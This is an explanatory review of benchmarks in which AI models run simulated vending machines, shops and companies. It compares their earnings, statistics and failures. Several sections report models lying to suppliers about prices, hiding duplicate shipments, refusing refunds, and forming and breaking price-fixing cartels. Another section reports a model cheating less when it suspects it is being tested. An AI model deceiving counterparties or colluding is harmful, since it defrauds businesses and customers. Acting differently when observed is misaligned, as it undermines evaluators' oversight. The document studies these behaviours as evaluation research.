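| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 |

The human, a beginner, gained $344 in 67 days, or about $5 a day, and the machine was still selling when the run ended. o3-mini gained more on average, $407, but slightly less per day, because its sales lasted 86 days and its runs continued after that.

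o3-mini was the only reasoning model in the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conversational model, made about four times as much profit on average but was less dependable: its net worth grew in three of five runs, against four of five for o3-mini. The two come from different developers, so the gap does not measure the effect of reasoning training. The closest match for o3-mini is GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small conversational model. o3-mini beat it by $325 on average, although its worst run was worse.

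Size had no consistent effect either. Sonnet finished far ahead of the smaller Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro finished $22 ahead of 1.5 Flash. But GPT-4o mini beat the full-size GPT-4o by $247, and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat 2.0 Pro by $64. (The average and worst results for 2.0 Pro are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run.)

Sonnet's good runs came from a daily routine of checking its balance and summarizing sales and stock. It also sent more emails than any other model, queried the sub-agent about what it had done, and identified that sales rose at weekends. o3-mini spent long periods just waiting for the next day, and its net worth stopped growing and then fell. Even in its best run, Sonnet made the costly mistake of repeatedly ordering new goods instead of restocking from its storeroom. Of the ten runs by these two models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

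Every model also had runs that failed. In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 days, the model acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and then couldn't stock the machine. It misinterpreted the rules to mean that ten days without sales would end the game, and declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the model's memory filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

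### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the same starting cash and daily fee, but the model has to trade for a simulated year unless it goes bankrupt first. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Trading conditions are also harder. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the deal after the model has agreed to it. Even honest suppliers push for a high price, so a model that accepts the first quote usually overpays. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The model has better tools for notes and reminders, which it needs because it still can't see its whole history. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, gives the limit as 69,000 tokens and mentions a price of $100 per million tokens for the model's output. Long reasoning may therefore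 cost the business money, which it never does in a choice battery.

The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock counted towards the score in the first version but no longer does, and cash left in the machine does not count either. An order that arrives in the last week loses money unless customers buy enough of it before the year ends.

The model's instructions are to maximise its profit and final balance, so, unlike in the token gamble, it doesn't have to guess the risk attitude of the person it is acting for.

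The game has no maximum score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. The calculation starts from the most profitable product that models found in early runs, a family-size bag of Doritos. It assumes a good player could bargain suppliers down to half price and would need about 60 days of sales data to find the best set-up. After that, the player would make $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,000. Epoch AI treats the figure as skilled human performance, but it is a calculation that depends heavily on the assumed discount.

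### Rising records and uneven families

When Vending-Bench 2 appeared, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with $5,478. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to $8,018 in February. Opus 4.7 then reached $10,937, Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, and GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515 by September. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The record had tripled in a year, to about a quarter of the $63,000 estimate.

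Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record-setting models and finds a gain of $822 a month. The line accounts for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95), but this close fit is less impressive than it looks, because records can only go up and the line excludes models that earned less than an earlier leader.

Results are more mixed across successive models from the same developer. The next table combines results from the leaderboard, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the two summaries above.

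| Family | Average final balance, in order of release |
|---|---|
| GPT | 5.4: $6,144; 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| GLM | 5.1: $5,634; 5.2: $8,314; 5.3: $8,164 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 4.8: below $7,343; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: $5,422; 5.2: $9,628 |

The GPT and Grok models improved with every release shown here, while the Opus models went up, down, up and down again. The figure for Opus 4.8 is an upper limit because the model was missing from the September top ten, where tenth place had $7,343. Andon Labs had already described it in *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) as much worse at the game than Opus 4.7. A partial explanation, from Anthropic's documentation, is that Opus 4.8 coped poorly with other agents that tried to exploit it. Suppliers in the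 game who switch the deal are agents of this kind.

Not all of these differences are reliable. Most scores are averages of five runs, and the September newcomers ran six times each. The leaderboard gives a ± figure for each model but doesn't define it:

| Model | Average | ± |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
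| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 |

The ± could be the standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary around the average, or the standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is. With five runs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 times the standard error. If the figures are standard deviations, GPT-6 Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is about four times its standard error and is very unlikely to be luck. If they are standard errors, the lead is only 1.8 times its standard error, and luck is still possible.

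On either reading, the $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is too small to rank them. The fall from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is just as uncertain. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but that gap is within Opus 5's own ± and may be partly due to chance. The $4,809 rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol is much harder to explain by chance.

### Size and reasoning effort within a family

The best comparison of sizes is between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model of the same generation. Sol earned $2,276 more. That gap is 3.7 times its standard error if the ± figures are standard deviations, and 1.6 times if they are standard errors, so it suggests that size helps but doesn't establish it. Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead of the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, but only by $814.

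GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol also come from the same generation, but Andon Labs puts the fees for a simulated year at $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol. Astra earned $1,087 more than Sol. Subtracting the fees from the final balances leaves about $14,705 for Astra and $14,324 for Sol, a difference of $381. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the price gap may reflect size, the amount of text each model writes, or both.

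There is no comparable evidence about reasoning effort. The leaderboard's top ten lists each model only once, so it doesn't show how the same model scores with less reasoning or none. The leading models of 2026 generally have reasoning training, so they can't be compared with conversational versions of themselves, as the open models could in the gambling experiments. The closest comparison is still between o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, which differ in more than their reasoning training.

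### Where the money came from

Andon Labs finds that most of the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. In 2025, most models' activity dropped off after about 120 days of the simulation.

The purchase price matters so much because it affects the profit on every sale. If a can sells for $2.50, a model that bought it for $1.00 makes $1.50, while one that paid $1.40 makes $1.10, or 27% less. The second model can't easily make up the difference by raising its price, because sales fall when prices rise, or by selling more cans, because the number of customers is limited.

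Models differed in how they dealt with suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro tended to look for a supplier that was cheap from the start, and kept searching or bargaining when quotes were too high. GPT-5.1 accepted suppliers' terms too readily. It once paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6. Avoiding these mistakes required knowledge of normal wholesale prices and skepticism toward suppliers who quoted more, rather than difficult arithmetic.

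Suppliers also charge less per unit on larger orders, so buying in bulk is a kind of gamble in which the buyer gets a discount but risks unsold stock. The model has to estimate its chances of selling the goods from its own records, and keep those records well enough to find them months later.

### Profit from deceiving suppliers

Some of the low prices came from lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This excludes ordinary memory mistakes.

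In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price, which cut the model's cost by 26%. In another run, the model lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the results as a previous distributor's terms. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

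Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers as well, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to remove from sale. Opus 5.5 refused to refund customers, and Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests. In a real shop, customers treated this way might not return. But Andon Labs doesn't list the treatment of customers among the main influences on sales, so refusing refunds may not reduce sales in the simulation.

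A balance of $14,428 therefore reflects both commercial judgement and a willingness to break rules, which the score doesn't penalise. The two are hard to separate, because an honest but stubborn buyer might have won some of the same discounts. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, though. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it earned more than all three models that did.

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its recent predecessors but made less money. Its weakness against exploitative agents could explain the lost money, so the result doesn't show that honesty reduced its earnings. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model turning down a price agreement because it was risky and probably against the rules, and describes its motive as fear of consequences more than ethics. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instead cited honesty and integrity.

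### Competition and price fixing

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. Andon Labs put the three September models through four games:

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

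All three earned less when they had to share customers, and GPT-6 Sol won three of the games. The other two differed by only $164.

Several models tried to protect their profits by agreeing with competitors not to undercut each other, which is usually illegal for real companies. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the July games, describes how one agreement collapsed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were each buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64, and Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

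Sol's move was a good choice between two prices. If a rival charges $2.15, charging $2.14 wins the rival's customers at almost no cost, which is a best response in the sense that STEER tests. But over a year rivals can respond, and Sol's advantage ended as soon as Opus 5 matched its price. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 itself broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3.

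The tendency to fix prices varied as much between releases as the balances did. Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered price fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time, although it continued to lie to suppliers. So a newer model may earn less in the Arena partly because it refuses to profit from price fixing. That can't explain why Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when playing alone, since there were no rivals to collude with.

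### Claude Fable 5.2 and the suspicion of a test

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November 2026 with $9,628, which was $4,206 more than Fable 5.1 had earned. GPT-5.6 Sol had placed fourth in September with almost exactly the same balance, so Fable 5.2's low rank partly reflects how quickly other models had improved.

Fable 5.2 also recognised the game. According to 新智元's account of Andon Labs' post on the model, Fable 5.2 recalled the original Vending-Bench paper, including the inputs to the hidden sales formula. It treated a supplier's going out of business as a possible trap, a customer's complaint as an exam question, and the companies it dealt with as possibly fake. Many of these suspicions were correct, since the game includes dishonest suppliers, planned failures and demands for refunds.

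The model did poorly even though it knew how the simulation worked. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. It also bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods, and had trouble keeping track of earlier information. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to the model's reluctance to take risks. A model can place small orders because it dislikes risk or because it expects the supplier to cheat, and the final balance doesn't show which.

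There is other evidence that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it expects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model an unrelated task that it could complete by cheating. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. If the effect carries over to trading, Fable 5.2 might order more boldly in a shop it believed was real, but it might also deal less honestly with suppliers.

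## AutoVend: good individual decisions and weak total returns

A final balance in Vending-Bench doesn't show which of a model's decisions made or lost money. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had each model run a network of vending machines and separately measured its prices, waste, stock levels and choice of products, as well as its final assets. The model with the best prices and the least waste finished fourth of five.

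### Twenty machines and one warehouse

In AutoVend, one agent runs 20 vending machines in Shanghai, each holding 200 units, for 180 simulated days. The agent starts on 1 January 2025 with 40,000 yuan, no stock and a catalogue of 1,372 products. The machines are at worksites, campuses, residential sites, offices and commercial sites such as hotels. Shi and colleagues built the simulator from the sales records of a real vending company.

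The agent pays for an order immediately, and the goods reach a shared warehouse about three days later. Customers can't buy them until the agent pays to visit a machine, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day regardless of how much work the visit includes. The agent also pays 0.03 yuan per unit per day for storage and a fixed fee of 80 yuan a day. Over the whole run, visiting every machine would cost 18,000 yuan if done weekly and 126,000 if done daily.

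The score is net assets, which count unexpired stock at cost, as in the first Vending-Bench. Overbuying therefore loses money only later, through rent and expiry.

Sales depend on the site, the product, its price, the weather, public holidays and how full the machine is. A half-empty machine sells less even of the products it still has. The agent's instructions include this information.

Shi and colleagues tested five models three times each at their highest reasoning effort. All had the same 18 tools, the same prompts and a notebook of up to 6,000 characters.

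### The newsvendor rule

The main baseline for the models was a fixed, rule-based policy that runs the same machines without a language model. It uses the solution to the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come.

Suppose a unit costs 3, sells for 5 and is worthless if it doesn't sell. One more unit earns 2 if a customer wants it and loses 3 otherwise. If p is the probability that nobody wants it, adding the unit is worthwhile as long as

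2 × (1 − p) > 3 × p

which means as long as p is below 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. The seller should therefore stock up to the 40th percentile of demand. In general, the right percentile is the profit on a sale divided by the sum of that profit and the loss on an unsold unit. This ratio is called the critical fractile.

For example, suppose demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10:

| Units stocked | Average sales | Average profit |
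|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | −2.5 |

Average demand is 5.5 units, but the seller does best by stocking 4 or 5 and loses money by stocking enough for the busiest day. Each extra unit is a gamble like those in the choice tests, and the rule is to stock it whenever its expected value is positive.

Most vending machine products keep longer than a newspaper. If an unsold unit can still sell next week, holding it costs only a week's rent, 0.21 yuan. With the same profit of 2 per sale, the target rises to 2/(2 + 0.21), or about the 90th percentile. A seller who makes a good profit on durable snacks should rarely run out of them.

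The baseline balances lost sales against storage and spoilage by estimating demand from the last 30 days, restocking each site weekly and ordering only the difference between its target and what it already has in stock or in transit. With a target of 30 units, 12 in stock and 10 in transit, it would order 8. It picks products by their past sales, adjusts prices through small trials and uses only information that is also available to the agents.

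Past sales can mislead both the baseline and the agents. When a machine sells out, the records don't include the customers who found nothing to buy, so demand looks lower than it was. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) analyses the newsvendor problem for sellers whose records have this gap.

### Whether models know the rule

Older language models made the same mistakes on the newsvendor problem as people. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model over several rounds. The models ordered too little of high-margin products and too much of low-margin ones. Caution can't explain this, since a cautious seller would order too little of both. GPT-4's orders were up to 70% further from the best order than people's were, while GPT-4o's were close to it. The models made these errors even when the prompt gave them the formula for the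 best order.

Some newer models can write excellent ordering rules. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 inventory problems in which a shop loses any sale it can't fill. The model's programs came within 0.5% of the best benchmark method on every problem. A general-purpose program by GPT-5.1, which is only eight months older, had costs 30–79% above the optimum on the six problems small enough to solve exactly.

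So a strong model's weak returns in AutoVend probably don't come from ignorance of such rules, although Baek didn't test any of the five models used in AutoVend. Baek also made the task easier by stating the demand distribution and all the costs in the prompts, and by letting the model run code. AutoVend's agents had to estimate demand themselves, and they could query a database but not run their own programs.

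A model that makes each order itself may also fail to adjust to the margin. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised the critical fractile from 0.50 to 0.95, which made running out much more costly relative to holding stock. With a formula, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47.0% to 59.7%. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose only from 73.6% to 76.4%, so the model held a lot of stock whether or not the margin justified it.

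Gemini still earned more than the formula overall, largely because some orders never arrived and the formula couldn't detect this. The best results came from showing Gemini the formula's recommendation and letting the model override it. Shi and colleagues didn't test that combination in AutoVend.

### Returns and component scores

GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the baseline:

| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Product choice | Waste | Pricing shortfall (yuan per machine per day) | Shelf space filled | Tool calls |
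|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 0.992 | 0.60% | 30.18 | 88.9% | 3,950 |
| Rule-based baseline | 210,970 | 1.034 | 0.17% | 4.32 | 64.7% | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 0.817 | 0.27% | 2.45 | 60.7% | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 0.622 | 1.85% | 4.22 | 82.4% | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 0.500 | 0.16% | 1.32 | 32.5% | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 0.661 | 0.60% | 3.29 | 42.3% | 517 |

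The product-choice score compares the expected gross profit of the agent's product range with that of a reference range. Shi and colleagues built the reference with a rule of thumb, so the agent can score above 1. Waste is the share of stock, by cost, that the agent lost to expiry or threw away early.

All 15 runs made money. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the baseline and none of the other 12 did, so a single bad run doesn't explain the other models' low averages. Kimi K3's results varied the most, with a standard deviation of 41,750 yuan, almost half its average.

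Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest pricing shortfall, the least waste and the highest gross profit per yuan invested in stock, but it earned only 63,040 yuan in 180 days, compared with the baseline's 170,970. Its shelves were two-thirds empty on average, and on 25.21% of site-days (one machine on one day) the machine was completely empty. That is equivalent to leaving about five of the 20 machines empty for the whole run. Sonnet often had suitable products in the warehouse at the time but hadn't paid for a visit to deliver them.

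The baseline wasted 0.17%, almost the same as Sonnet, while keeping its shelves about twice as full, so low waste doesn't require bare shelves. DeepSeek kept its machines stocked, but with less suitable products. Its machines were empty on only 1.67% of site-days, which is what three days without stock at the start would produce. Between day 16 and the end, neither DeepSeek nor GPT-6.1 Sol let a machine run completely empty, but GPT-6.1 Sol earned about twice as much per machine per day after visit fees.

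Final assets correlated more closely with product choice and shelf fill than with pricing or waste. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best of the five models on both product choice and shelf fill. The correlation is weak evidence because it covers only six operators, but it fits the simulation, in which a fuller machine sells more of every product.

GPT-6.1 Sol was also far more active, making about 22 tool calls a day. Kimi K3 made fewer than three, including the one required to end the day. But more calls did not always bring higher earnings, since GLM-5.3-Flash earned more than DeepSeek with a third of the calls.

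The ranking changes again if returns are divided by the cost of running the model. DeepSeek's assets grew by 31,010 yuan per dollar of fees, against 1,117 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But these figures imply fees of about $3 per run for DeepSeek and $240 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At about seven yuan to the dollar, GPT-6.1 Sol's fees are less than 1% of what it earned, so an owner with one set of 20 machines would still make far more money with GPT-6.1 Sol.

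### Why the most profitable model had the worst prices

The pricing shortfall is the expected gross profit an agent loses by charging its own prices instead of the best prices a search could find for the same site, products and stock. An empty machine has no shortfall because it earns nothing at any price. A well-stocked machine at a busy site can lose a lot from a small pricing error because the error affects many sales.

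This explains part of GPT-6.1 Sol's shortfall, but probably not all of it. Its shortfall was 23 times Sonnet's, while its assets grew only 4.3 times as fast. As a share of asset growth per machine per day, the shortfall was about 40% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for the baseline and 8% for Sonnet. These percentages are only a rough guide because asset growth is measured after paying for rent and visits, but GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have priced badly even allowing for its sales volume.

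Sonnet set good prices, but little money depended on them. With perfect prices and the same stock, it would have earned 1.32 yuan more per machine per day, or about 4,750 yuan over the whole run, but it finished 107,930 yuan behind the baseline. The same calculation for GPT-6.1 Sol gives almost 109,000 yuan, so the model that earned the most also had the most to gain from better prices.

Another component score also needs careful interpretation because it does not reflect how well an agent chose its products. At six points in each run, Shi and colleagues calculated how much an agent could gain by swapping its existing product ranges between sites. GPT-6.1 Sol was 7.05% below the best arrangement, compared with 2.61% for the baseline. DeepSeek and Kimi K3 had little to gain from swaps, but their product choices were poor to begin with. An agent that stocked every machine with the same unpopular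 drinks would have no gap, because swapping them would change nothing.

High earners have clear weaknesses in other simulations too. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most and ended with 1,431,425 yuan, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but its profit was about average.

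### Four failures

Shi and colleagues also read through the agents' actions and described four failures. They chose these as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each problem was.

On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites with 49 allocations, and the simulator rejected them all. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, but the warehouse didn't have enough of the products the agent wanted to move. The agent ended the day and waited for a delivery.

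In another run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of the products needed restocking, but others had sold nothing in that period. One product already had 2,158 unexpired units in the warehouse, which cost about 65 yuan a day in rent, and the agent bought 80 more. The baseline's rule prevents this mistake because it subtracts current stock from the target before ordering.

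DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent too much on visits. It visited a campus machine on day 125 and again on day 126, when it added just four units. The second visit cost 35 yuan, but the machine had made only 5.14 yuan of gross profit since the first.

The fourth failure is the most informative about learning. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites, but the warehouse had only three units left. The simulator rejected all four requests, and the agent then sent the three units to one site. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way.

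This error cost very little, since rejected requests don't incur a visit fee. However, the agent fixed the mistake without changing the procedure that caused it. It could have written a rule in its notebook to check the stock first. Its conversation history also carried over from day to day, though the harness compressed older parts. A choice battery can't detect this kind of failure, because it never requires the model to apply what it learned from one question to a later one.

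Written lessons may not be enough to change what a model does. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters write a lesson after each failed task, then trained the lesson into a small add-on to the model's parameters. On a set of research tasks, this training raised the share of tasks solved by 10.3 percentage points compared with putting the lessons in the prompt. It also nearly doubled how reliably the agent's corrections held up over three encounters with the same task. These were separate tasks rather than one long business, so it is unclear how much the method would help a model run a shop.

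Mistakes are harder to correct when no error message follows. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop in which each product had its own demand. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would bring more customers to the rest, and cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max decided on day 282 that the year would end on day 285 and stopped adding products. It had 83 days left, and it noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

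### Slower growth in the later months

In AutoVend, daily asset growth was lower on days 136–165 than on days 16–45 in 13 of the 15 runs, and the average fell for all five models. If the agents were learning from experience, one might expect them to earn more over time.

This doesn't prove they failed to learn, because the two periods differ in other ways. The first runs from 16 January to 14 February and includes the Chinese New Year, while the second runs from 16 May to 14 June. Weather and holidays affect sales differently at each kind of site. The agents also entered the second period with months of accumulated stock, some of it unsaleable, so even a better policy could have earned less. And the comparison leaves out anything they learned in the first 15 days, which they began with no sales history.

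Several agents improved on individual measures such as waste or pricing. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but higher warehouse and visit costs used up most of the gain. An agent can learn which products sell and still lose the benefit by storing too many of them or delivering them too often.

A fairer test would copy the state of the business on day 136, give one copy to the experienced agent and the other to a fresh agent with no notes or history, and compare their earnings. Both agents would then start with the same stock in the same season.

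Fan and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by looking at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of their 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by the team that built the benchmark, showed the clearest improvement.

### One world and five developers

Every model run used the same simulated world and random seed. Repeated runs therefore show how much a model's decisions vary, but not whether it would do as well in another city or with different costs. The baseline's result barely changed across three seeds, averaging 208,730 yuan with a standard deviation of 2,260, but no one has published a similar check for the models. The baseline may also suit this world unusually well because the same people designed both.

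AutoVend can't show whether size or reasoning training helps, because its five models come from five developers and all ran at their highest reasoning effort.

MerchantBench does include two pairs of models from the same developer, each tested in two harnesses. ReAct is a minimal loop, while Hermes adds code execution, planning and memory. These are the average final assets over three runs, in yuan:

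| Model | ReAct | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,560 | 16,710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14,470 | 24,690 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20,660 | 59,460 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20,740 | 29,420 |
| Rule-based baseline | 24,480 | – |

In the ReAct harness, all four models did worse than the baseline, a separate program that uses neither harness. In Hermes, three of them beat it, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so only narrowly. DeepSeek's higher-tier model, Pro, earned less than Flash in both harnesses. Qwen3.7-Max and the lower-tier Plus earned almost the same in ReAct, but Max earned twice as much as Plus in Hermes. That lead is uncertain because the standard deviation of Max's three Hermes runs was 55% of their average.

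## Simulated companies and real shops

Vending simulations test buying, pricing and restocking. Many companies must also pay staff, fulfil contracts and make investments that take months to return a profit. Three simulations from 2026 include these tasks, so they can show whether the same models do well in a different kind of business. Tests with real customers and real money are rarer, and most are short.

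### YC-Bench: staff, contracts and bad clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year. Each model began with $200,000, a fixed staff of eight and six possible clients. The company earns money by finishing tasks on time, and a missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. Each completed task also raises the pay of everyone who worked on it, so a company that accepts too many low-paying tasks slowly becomes unprofitable. Loyalty to a client helps, because tasks take only half as much work once the client fully trusts the company.

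About a third of the clients are traps. They offer good fees, but the simulator at least triples the work once the model accepts a task. The model can identify these clients only from their records of failed tasks. It sees just its last 20 turns, so it has to write down which clients to avoid.

Suppose the staff can do 300 units of work a day, and a task needs 1,200 units within eight days. They finish in four. If the client triples the work, the task takes 12 days and fails. The model can cause the same failure by accepting three tasks from honest clients at once, because each task then gets 100 units of work a day and takes 12 days. All three would succeed if the model accepted them one at a time.

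He and colleagues ran each model three times. These are the results for six of the 12:

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Model fees per run | Notes per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | $86.07 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | $7.62 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 | $23.08 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | $1.83 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | $18.06 | 4.6 |
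| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | $5.03 | 0.4 |

Only the top three models consistently finished above $200,000, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. GLM-5 earned almost as much as Opus 4.6 for about one-eleventh of the fees. The $60,000 difference in their earnings is too small to rank them, since one of Opus's three runs ended with only $750,000.

He and colleagues attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to bad clients. For half of the models, these clients' tasks made up a larger share of the tasks they accepted than of the tasks on the market, so these models would have done better by choosing at random. In two-thirds of the runs, the model never listed a client to avoid in its notes.

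Many other failures came from poor staffing, even though the models could look up exactly how much work a task needed and how fast each employee worked. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the correct formula for checking whether a task would meet its deadline, along with a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four tasks without checking any, and it averaged about seven tasks at once over the whole run. The instruction to run several tasks at once when possible, which every model received, may have contributed.

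Grok 4.20 also identified its problems without acting on them. With six days of cash left, it accepted a task from a client whose tasks it had never completed successfully. Note-taking was the strongest predictor of success, according to He and colleagues, but Sonnet took notes more often than GLM-5 and still went bankrupt twice.

In YC-Bench, higher-tier models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better than lower-tier ones. GPT-5.4 beat its Mini version, which beat Nano, and Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.6. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite finished ahead of the higher-tier Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took no notes and went bankrupt twice. These are product tiers, and the developers don't publish the models' sizes. YC-Bench also doesn't test the same model at different levels of reasoning effort.

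### CEO-Bench: one good run out of three

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models a software company with $1 million and no customers. Over 500 simulated days, the model sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large customers. It can also write and run programs to analyse the company's records. The score is the cash left at the end.

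Every model ran three times with the same random seed, but the results still varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The main results use each model's best run, which puts Sol close to Claude Fable 5's $12.6 million. Sol's average was about $3.8 million if the bankruptcies are counted as zero.

Thirteen of the 16 models finished even their best run with less than the $1 million they started with. CEO-Bench includes five pairs of successive models from the same product line:

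| Older and newer model | Best final cash | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | $33,260, then $11,313,982 | 401, then 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 | $70,620, then $2,399,209 | 414, then 378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 | $38,166, then $64,459 | 419, then 471 |
| GLM-5.1, 5.2 | bankrupt, then $54,327 | 156, then 377 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash | bankrupt, then $75,126 | 137, then 500 |

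In all five pairs, the newer model's best run beat the older model's. In the last three pairs, though, the newer model still lost more than 90% of its money. Sol and Opus 4.8 earned far more than their predecessors in their best runs but survived for less time on average. With three runs each, that drop could be chance, but it would matter to an owner with only one company.

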